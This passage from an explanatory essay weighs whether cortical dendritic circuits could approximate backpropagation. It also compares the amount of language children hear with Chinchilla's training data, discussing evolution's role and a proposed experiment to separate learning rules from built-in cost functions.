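4. The error slightly changes how strongly the cell fires. Each synapse from the lower area then changes in proportion to the incoming activity multiplied by the difference between the cell's actual firing and the firing that the lower area's signals predict.

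Each synapse uses only information available at its own cell. In simulations, the circuit learned regression and classification tasks. Sacramento and colleagues proved that the circuit's weight changes approach those of backpropagation, but only if the feedback is very weak and the downward connections have the same strengths as the upward ones. In their simulations, the downward connections were either random or learned separately, so the circuit followed related methods rather than exact backpropagation.

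If the feedback has strength λ, the error shrinks by a factor of λ at each layer, starting with the output, so weak feedback leaves little error signal in the lower layers. With λ = 0.1, the error two layers below the output is 0.1³, or a thousandth, of its original size. A larger learning rate can make up for this in a calculation, but a signal that small might be lost in the noise of real neurons. The model also pairs each inhibitory cell with one particular cell in the next area, and there is only partial evidence for this pairing.

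Together with the predictive-coding networks that can approximate backpropagation, this model makes it harder to argue that the brain could not learn in a similar way. But the fact that such circuits could approximate backpropagation is not evidence that the cortex contains them. If experimenters found such error signals on the distant branches of cells in many areas, and showed that the signals guide synaptic changes, the success of AI would become much better evidence about the brain.

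### A child's words and a model's tokens

The brain learns from far less language than current models do, whatever rule it uses. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, used an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, which is about 12,000 to 42,000 times as many.

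The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model also learned some law, medicine and computer programming that few 12-year-olds know. Children also see and touch what people are talking about, and can ask questions. But children born blind learn to speak fluently, so sight can't account for the whole difference.

Zador's point that evolution did much of the brain's training in advance explains part of the gap, but evolution can't have done the same job as pretraining. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times the human genome's maximum capacity. Evolution also couldn't have prepared children for the vocabulary of English, which is too recent. It could have provided a good learning rule, a suitable brain structure and useful cost functions, so its role is more like designing an AI system than training it on text.

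It is still unclear how much of this preparation is specific to language. According to the review *Brain-AI convergence*, people long thought that the core of language was innate, but computational work has shown that some abilities that once seemed impossible to learn can be learned from experience. A general learning rule could therefore explain more of how people learn language than earlier linguists believed, although the brain may still need some evolved preparation to learn from so few words.

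Researchers could train networks on recordings of what one child sees and hears to test whether the child's advantage comes more from a better learning algorithm or from built-in cost functions. They would keep the data the same and change either the learning rule or the cost functions. If simple cues like the one for recognising hands closed most of the gap between network and child while the network still used backpropagation, this would favour Marblestone's explanation. If only a new learning rule closed it, Byrnes would have a much stronger case that current AI lacks the brain's most important algorithm.
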